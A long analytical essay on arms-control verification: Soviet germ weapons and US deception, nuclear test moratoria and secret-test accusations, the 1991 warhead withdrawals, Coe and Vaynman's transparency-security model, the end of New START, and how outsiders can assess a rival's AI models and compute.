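Some of the programme's strongest supporters wanted it for other reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs but a single weapon would get full support. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ-weapons programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Both men could strengthen their case by saying the United States was working on the same thing.

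Zilinskas gives six reasons for the Soviet decision: an older programme to build on, a civilian industry that could conceal the work, lobbying by scientists, a military habit of copying Western technology, the military balance with the United States and China, and a good chance of keeping the secret. A truthful and convincing American message would have weakened the scientists' argument but left most of the others in place.

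American openness did not convince Soviet officials. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American germ-weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials claimed that the United States had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of the old buildings could not disprove. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the American programme was continuing and that they had to match it.

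### The American deception

American intelligence had encouraged that suspicion with a covert campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret germ-weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Polyakov passed on false reports that American work continued despite Nixon's announcement. Another operation used Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant whom the FBI had arranged for a Soviet naval attaché to meet in 1959. That operation was mainly about chemical weapons, but according to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff thought it might also have spurred Soviet work on germ weapons.

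The timing limits how much the deception can explain. In a Russian archive, Garthoff found a reference to an August 1967 decree that called for Soviet preparations to match a large American chemical and germ-weapons effort. The American germ-weapons programme was real at that time. The main Soviet decision was made by 1971, so later false reports cannot have caused it. Earlier ones could have contributed to it, and to the Soviet leaders' decision to step up the work again in January 1973.

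Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude only that the deception may have reinforced what Soviet leaders already believed. The deception is not among the six reasons Zilinskas later listed. He also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew from their raw reports that the United States had given up its weapons. If so, Polyakov did not fool them, but his reports still gave Smirnov and his allies something to show doubters.

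The Soviet programme would probably have gone ahead without the deception. But the United States had disarmed while its own agents told Moscow that it had not, which would have made it harder for anyone there to argue for stopping the programme.

### How the programme came to light

American intelligence on Soviet germ weapons in the 1970s was sparse and often unreliable. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

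Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States protested in private. Soviet leaders chose to continue the cover-up, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. That September Russia promised to let British and American officials visit its germ-weapons sites, but it never opened the military laboratories. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to saying that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

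Access to American sites changed at least one Soviet official's mind. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, toured them in December 1991, when the Soviet germ weapons programme was almost twenty years old. He later wrote that the visit had convinced him there was no American programme.

American openness also had a drawback. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents about its old programme, and a Soviet germ bomblet later turned out to look very much like an American design.

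### The test moratorium of 1958–61

A nuclear explosion in the open air is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. It scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

Underground explosions were harder to detect. In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts. They thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of doubtful events. No one built the network, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated a treaty.

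Underground tests soon looked even easier to hide. New American data showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern, a technique called decoupling, could weaken the shock by a factor of about 300. His figure was too high. According to a National Academies report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the best result on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the likely range for harder rock is 20 to 40.

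There is no good evidence that any of the three countries tested a weapon in secret during the moratorium. American scientists did carry out about 35 experiments at Los Alamos that produced brief nuclear reactions, each releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. The government did not count these as nuclear tests or announce them.

The moratorium was informal, and weapons designers on both sides wanted to test. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not agreed to the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that tests would restart, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected. The Soviet Union announced the decision on 30 August and exploded a bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more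 than 50 tests, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons.

Better monitoring would not have prevented the Soviet tests, because Khrushchev wanted everyone to notice them. But he hid the preparations, which must have taken months and continued while his diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. The United States replied with underground tests within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

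The treaty that followed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. These were the easiest to detect, and each side could rely on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other monitoring that a state runs without its rival's cooperation. A ban on underground tests had failed because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Both sides then moved their testing underground.

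In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but mistrust and accusations of cheating kept the treaty from taking effect until 1990. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, counts about 300 more underground tests by each side in the meantime. Many of the American accusations came from a measurement error. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so American formulas made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

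### Recent accusations of secret tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but is not yet in force. Nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. The major powers have instead kept to voluntary moratoria on testing. North Korea carried out the last full-scale test in 2017.

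On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling. He also repeated an earlier American assessment that Russia had carried out supercritical tests, which start a self-sustaining chain reaction (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was looking for an excuse to resume testing. Russia also denies breaking its moratorium.

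The public evidence against China comes mainly from a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. The station recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the American official Christopher Yeaw says there is "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not tell what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found the signal consistent with an explosion, but said it could also have come from an earthquake. NORSAR could not locate the source precisely.

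IBTimes UK's *US Accuses China of Cheating on Nuclear Test Ban* reports that satellite images of Lop Nur neither support nor disprove the accusation. Nobody has announced finding the radioactive traces that would be direct proof, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

Rombach thinks a secret nuclear test is the more likely explanation. The State Department estimates that the signal corresponds to 10 tons of TNT. If decoupling (muffling the blast in a cavern) weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true size was 200 to 400 tons, far more than any permitted experiment would need. He thinks the second event was the cavern collapsing. But the larger figure is supposed to support the claim of decoupling, and it already assumes decoupling. Without decoupling, the explosion was about 10 tons, which conventional explosives could produce. The United States may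 have better secret evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

China would have more to gain from secret tests than the United States or Russia. It carried out 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so it has less data for checking computer models of new warheads. The table shows the CTBTO's detection limit alongside the National Academies' judgments on what small tests can achieve.

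| Size of explosion | What a state could learn | Can the global network detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barely a chain reaction | Whether a weapon is safe, and limited checks of computer models | No |
| Up to 100 tons | How to build simple low-yield weapons | Not reliably |
| 100 to 1,000 tons | Whether improved and compact designs work | From about 500 tons, unless decoupling hides it |

The detection limit can be much lower at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with past explosions. But the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the organisation's sensors would never detect explosions with yields close to zero. The treaty relies on inspectors to detect those, but they cannot inspect any site until it takes effect. When Floyd spoke, about 250 experts were practising such an inspection in Namibia.

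The dispute with Russia may arise partly because the treaty does not define an explosion. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggests in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that Russia and China may think the treaty allows very small chain reactions. The United States reads it as allowing none, although its own scientists produced small ones during the 1958–61 moratorium. Some explosions are small enough to fit inside a steel vessel. The Soviet Union had vessels that could contain the force of 50 kilograms of TNT, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*.

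Such accusations could end the moratorium whether or not they are true. In October 2025 President Trump cited Russian and Chinese testing when he said the United States would test "on an equal basis". His energy secretary soon played this down. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Russia says it will respond if the United States tests. Rombach argues that an open return to testing would hurt the United States most, because the country would give up the lead it has from its old test data and better laboratories.

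Both sides have turned down chances to settle the matter. China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to Nevada. The United States has not ratified the treaty that would allow inspections in China.

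On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). American and Chinese officials have also talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear sites. According to one source in CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, China raised the idea first.

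### The warhead withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for battlefield use. He did so without a treaty or any means of checking what the Soviet Union did in return. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar promises on 5 October, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

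| Type of weapon | American promise | Soviet and Russian promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines |
| Ships and attack submarines | Remove all tactical weapons and destroy many of them | Remove all tactical weapons and destroy a third of them |
| Air defence | None | Destroy half of the missile warheads |
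| Aircraft | Keep bombs in Europe, but fewer of them | Destroy half of the bombs |

Both governments wanted to get rid of many of these weapons anyway. American artillery shells in West Germany had a range of only a few dozen kilometres, so after German reunification they would have landed on an ally or on newly democratic countries. The American navy found nuclear weapons on ships a nuisance. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and an attempted coup in August had increased the risk that unauthorized people would get hold of some of its warheads. Bush hoped his announcement would make it easier for Gorbachev to bring them under control.

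Either side would also have gained little by cheating. Each still had thousands of long-range warheads, so a secret reserve of artillery shells would not have given it a decisive advantage.

By mid-1992 the United States had brought home its ground-based and naval tactical nuclear weapons, and it dismantled its last nuclear artillery shells in 2003. The Soviet Union and then Russia moved thousands of warheads out of Eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics by spring 1992. Governments there could confirm that the weapons had left but could not see what happened to them in Russia. In 2005 Russia said it had cut its tactical arsenal to a quarter of the 1991 level.

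But it had never said how many weapons it started with. Outside estimates for 1991 ran from about 12,000 to almost 22,000, so a quarter of the arsenal could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,500 weapons. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping nuclear warheads for its ground forces, despite Gorbachev's promise to destroy them. Many modern Russian missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so outsiders cannot tell by counting missiles whether Russia kept those warheads.

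Estimates of Russia's tactical warheads still differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an American admiral, who said in March 2026 that Russia had up to 2,000, and the Federation of American Scientists, which estimated 1,477. Either number would be far below the 1991 total, and the State Department said in a 2026 report that it saw no sign of a large increase.

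### Why some promises lasted longer

A tactical warhead in a closed bunker is about as easy to hide as a germ-weapons laboratory. Yet Russia appears to have destroyed most of its tactical warheads, while the Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme. The Soviet Union also resumed open-air nuclear tests, although they were the hardest of the three to hide.

Each government's own interest in the weapons explains more about its restraint. The United States had little use for germ weapons and did without them, even though it did not know what the Soviet Union was doing. Soviet scientists and generals had several reasons to want them, and their false belief that the United States had a programme gave them another. In 1958 weapons designers on both sides wanted to test, and the pause in nuclear tests lasted less than three years. In 1991 neither government wanted most of the warheads it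 gave up.

Three cases are a small sample, and it is easy to conclude in hindsight that a government never wanted what it gave up. A government's aims can also change. As Russia's conventional forces weakened after 1991, it came to see its remaining tactical nuclear weapons as a valuable counterweight to NATO, and it has refused American proposals to limit them.

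## What verification does and why states refuse it

Inspectors with free access could have settled many of the doubts about Soviet germ weapons, nuclear tests and warheads. Verification means any way, agreed or unilateral, of checking whether a rival has what it says it has and does what it promised, from satellite photographs to a team counting warheads in a bunker. It gives governments evidence where they would otherwise have only the rival's word. Inspections cost far less than an arms race, yet governments have usually refused them.

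In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute states' refusals to a transparency–security trade-off. Inspections that show a state is complying can also reveal information that makes it less secure. In Iraq, one of their cases, inspectors looking for weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein protected himself. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the refusals, because a government can prove that it is not building missiles by letting its rival look inside its factories, even though it cannot prove that it would fight.

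### Open or closed

In the model, state B may arm, and state A tries to find out whether it does. In each period they divide something worth 1, such as control of a disputed territory. A either offers B a share or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arms. The investment may fail, but if it succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on.

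A may also notice an investment that has failed. A has a better chance of noticing if B is open, because of inspections, overflights or B's own reports. If B is closed, A has to rely on spies and national technical means. A can miss a weapons programme but never detects one that does not exist.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or acts against it. Coe and Vaynman stress that B stays closed to keep A from learning anything else that would help it in a war or an arms race. B is not trying to hide the arming itself, since A expects it.

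In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers better terms in return. Both then avoid the expense of arming or the damage of conflict, which leaves a surplus they can share. The deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B does better by complying. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

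### How much detection a deal needs

A deal without inspections only has to meet the transparency requirement. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 says that such a deal is possible exactly when B's expected loss from breaking it is at least as large as its expected gain from trying to arm:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the discount factor, or how much a state values the next period compared with this one. Arming costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. S is the surplus from the deal, and G is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than under the punishment for getting caught. B loses the deal both when it succeeds and when A catches it, so the left side of the inequality includes both probabilities.

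Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, arming succeeds 10% of the time and costs 0.2, being armed is worth 8, and the surplus is 2. The condition becomes

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 ≥ 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2,

or 0.19 + 1.71τ ≥ 0.56. A must therefore detect cheating with a chance of at least about 22% per period.

At 22%, B would just break even on average if it kept trying to cheat. About one time in three, it would get its weapons before A noticed, for a net gain of only 6 because it would give up the surplus of 2. The other two times, it would lose the 2 and gain nothing. In either case, it would also have to pay for arming throughout.

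The necessary chance of detection depends heavily on these numbers. It rises to 62% if arming succeeds 20% of the time, rises to 66% if being armed is worth 16, and falls to 5% if the surplus is 4. So weapons that a state can build quickly, or that would change the balance of power, need much closer monitoring. For the same reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a rival that already has a hundred.

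### When inspections sink the deal

Suppose A's satellites and spies give it only a 10% chance of detecting cheating. A deal is then possible only if B lets inspectors in. If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, A would be no worse off under a deal with perfect inspections than with no deal.

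But inspectors see other things too. Let g be the value to A, in a war or arms race, of what they learn. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything the two states are dividing is worth 20 over time. Without a deal they would get 18 between them, because conflict would destroy the surplus of 2. The security requirement is then

1 + 0.95 × (18 + g) + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2 ≤ 20.

The left side adds up this period's 1, what A could get by attacking in the next period, and what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. If the total exceeds 20, no division can satisfy both states. In this example, g can be at most about 1.4.

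The table applies both conditions. It assumes that the alternative to a deal is conflict, and that inspections improve A's prospects in that conflict by as much as they worsen B's.

| Value to A of each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 26% | 38% | Yes |
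| 1 | 36% | 24% | No |

As A grows stronger, it wants more for itself, which leaves less to reward B for complying, so deterring B from cheating requires a higher level of detection. In the last row, inspections good enough to convince A are too dangerous for B.

The trade-off is worst when other secrets are close to what inspectors must check. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and often civilian, but designing a bomb takes little space and can be done on a military base that holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

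### Ships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, but neither provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspections to check the number of ships or the size of their guns were "clearly unnecessary". Spies could miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty expected to hear about any large violation. The limits restrained naval building until the mid-1930s.

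Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could quickly expand its army, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Spies could not easily tell a civilian aircraft industry from a military one, so any limits would have needed inspectors.

The great powers knew that arms inspections were possible because Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War. British and French officials thought the system had worked better than it had. From the mid-1920s, Germany secretly trained military pilots at a base in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

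France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French that the promise was worth little. American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

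Britain was therefore hiding weakness, partly from a friendly country. The evidence is good because ministers and admirals were writing for each other, not the public. It does not prove that Britain's consent would have produced a lasting agreement. Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament conference in October 1933, and a government determined to rearm would not have accepted inspectors for long.

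Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones. They found little sign of this in the records. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

### Satellites and inspectors in the Cold War

As early as 1951, CIA analysts wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The Soviet Union refused to accept inspectors on its territory until the late 1980s. American governments kept proposing inspections, but some of these proposals were insincere. Officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse and would not have accepted the same inspections at home, so a demand for inspections is not always evidence that a state wants them.

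In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also privately decided that inspections would not be in their country's interest, because inspectors might learn too much about American warheads. Yet in 1972 the two countries agreed in SALT I to limit missile launchers without inspections. They limited launchers rather than missiles because each side could count silos and submarines in satellite images but could not see the missiles inside them.

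Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. That is probably only part of the explanation, because American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1961. The freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was another reason to reject it.

The missiles had also changed, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its long-range missiles. By the early 1970s it kept the missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. American analysts could now easily tell them apart.

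The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, included inspections. The missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night undetected by satellites. The United States had first asked for inspections at any time and in any place. As a treaty became more likely, officials began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories, including stealth technology. They nicknamed the request for inspections anywhere the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

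The INF Treaty addressed Soviet concerns about inspection by limiting what inspectors could see. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different dimensions, so American inspectors at the factory gate used a kind of X-ray scanner to check the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Soviet officials still worried about the scanner, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

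Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The civilian leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military but do little to change the balance of power.

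This fits the model, but causation may also have run the other way. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and a leader who wants a deal has a motive to believe that inspections are safe.

### What the model leaves out

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

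Coe and Vaynman simplify the problem. In their model, state B is either open or closed, whereas real governments bargain over where inspectors may go and how much notice they must give. Inspections cost nothing, and state A never raises a false alarm, although American scientists raised them for years by overestimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder, because a state could comply and still be punished.

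More importantly, each state in the model knows what the other would gain from arming or fighting, so neither can misjudge the other's aims. American officials arguably made that mistake when they took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons.

The model also assumes that both sides want to save the cost of arming. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the political scientist Weisiger (2024) argues that this desire is often missing. Leaders took the danger of nuclear war seriously enough only after the Cuban missile crisis, and nothing comparable has happened since. A government that seems eager for a treaty may also have to make concessions elsewhere to get one. Some Russian officials, for example, would prefer to keep arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine.

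A third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting B and telling A only whether B is complying. The IAEA has a role somewhat like this. But A has to trust the inspectors to report violations, and B has to trust them to keep everything else secret. Iraq had good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets, since American intelligence had used the UN's inspection teams to gather information.

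### When weapons look like civilian technology

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. If the uses look alike, a rival needs closer monitoring to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon can learn about many other weapons and products.

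Outsiders can more easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology when military versions look different, come from different factories or sit in different places, or when converting a civilian version takes a long time. Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 technologies. Because some changed over time, this gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
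| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Satellites, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in using inspections to show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

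This holds best for a country that does not expect an attack on the nuclear plants themselves. Vaynman and Volpe accept that inspections could help an enemy choose targets at those plants, but they regard the damage as limited. Iran has had reason to doubt that since the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

American and Soviet negotiators discussed limiting anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. One problem was telling weapons from other spacecraft, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and American officials could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites supported so many military and commercial activities that the Reagan administration thought what they disclosed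 could pose an unacceptable risk.

The pattern is clear, though it depends on Vaynman and Volpe's own judgments about how to classify each technology. Only two of their 29 cases fall in the most favourable group, and both come from the US-Soviet rivalry. The only agreement in the least favourable group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. They expect artificial intelligence to belong to that group too, and suggest that governments try to regulate what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. Violations of such rules, however, become visible only after the damage is done.

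### The visit to Sary Shagan

Rivals can sometimes settle a narrow dispute with a single visit, even without a treaty. In the 1980s the Pentagon warned that lasers at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, might be able to damage American satellites. In July 1989 the Soviet government let American scientists, members of Congress and journalists visit the site. The lasers they found were far too weak to damage satellites.

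The Americans' visit to Sary Shagan worked because the disagreement was about specific equipment in one place. The Soviet health minister's 1972 tour of American germ-weapons buildings had settled nothing, because the suspected work could have been anywhere. The Americans at Sary Shagan still could not rule out a stronger laser at another site, and their hosts decided what they saw.

The Soviet Union could have ended this suspicion years earlier. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal anything that would help it, but a state may keep secrets out of habit or because its officials do not want a rival to know how little they have achieved.

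Working together can also change what each side thinks it can detect. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of joint experiments in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried out instruments for monitoring nuclear tests. Both governments then revised their views of how well the instruments worked.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The nuclear policy expert Pavel Podvig told Meduza, in *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026), that the treaty's inspections, data exchanges and notifications were more valuable than these limits.

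Most of that information had already stopped years before the treaty expired.

| What the treaty provided | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| 18 on-site inspections a year | Stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic; Russia closed its sites in August 2022 |
| Data on each side's forces, twice a year | Russia stopped sending it in 2023, and the United States followed |
| Notifications about changes to those forces | The same |
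| Technical data from missile tests | The same |
| Legal limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Ended on 5 February 2026 |

Russia said it closed its sites to inspection because Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, according to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. It later made its return to the treaty conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine. Neither reason has much to do with the secrets that inspectors might learn. Both countries had also accepted the same inspections for years, so politics explains Russia's refusal better than the transparency–security trade-off does.

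Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement before the deadline. American officials wanted a future treaty to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. By August, Kommersant was reporting that Russia and the United States were not talking about a replacement. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

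Each government now has to estimate the other's forces from national technical means, which can be quite good. The United States used them to judge that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. That judgment is cautious but far more precise than the American estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960.

Warhead numbers are the hardest to verify. Analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, and both countries have missiles with room for more. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many warheads each country could add.

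| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Land-based missiles** | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| **Submarines** | 400–500 | 200–300 |
| **Bombers** | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

These figures describe what each country could do, not what it has done. American officials argued over the same distinction in the missile gap debate. The Federation expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they have less information.

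The United States could load the extra warheads onto its bombers within days or weeks, but each submarine would have to return to port, and fully loading the land-based missiles would take more money and staff than the country can easily spare. A rival would therefore have some chance of noticing a large increase before it was complete.

The Federation also describes "cooperative technical means", a way to verify a future agreement without inspectors. The two countries would agree to use government or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track heavy bombers. This would avoid most of the risks of letting inspectors onto a base, but each side would still have to guess how many warheads the missiles carry.

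## What can be checked about a rival's AI

As with missiles, outsiders can observe only part of a rival's AI programme. They can photograph a data centre and estimate its power use, but they cannot see what its computers are doing.

| | How outsiders check | Who does it | How far off they can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Released models** | Running them on tests | Government institutes, independent firms, rival companies | By months, depending on the tests |
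| **Chips and data centres** | Sales records, satellite images, power supply | Governments, research groups | By a factor of two for one site, ten or more for smuggled chips |
| **Training methods** | Published papers, former staff, leaks | Rival companies, spies | Unknown |
| **Unreleased models** | Results the developer chooses to publish | Specialists in the field | Results show a minimum, never a maximum |
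| **Military use** | Purchasing records, exercises, spies | Governments, academics | Unknown |

### Testing released models

Outsiders can test a model most reliably when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

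In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. On software and cybersecurity tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. In May 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek's newer V4 model was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek had put the gap at three to six months in its own report.

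The choice of tests can explain a difference like that. Training a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, can make its score overstate its ability. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it the wrong tools or too little time. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so its results are more convincing when independent testers get similar ones.

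Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026. By September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because American companies had released newer models, so a model's ranking depends a lot on when someone checks it.

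That September, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude. If the accusation is true, anyone testing those companies' online services may partly have been testing an American model. Testers can avoid this problem by downloading the companies' model weights and testing those instead.

### Counting chips

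Developers need processing power, or compute, to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Only a few companies make the best chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Outsiders can therefore judge a rival's compute better than its training methods.

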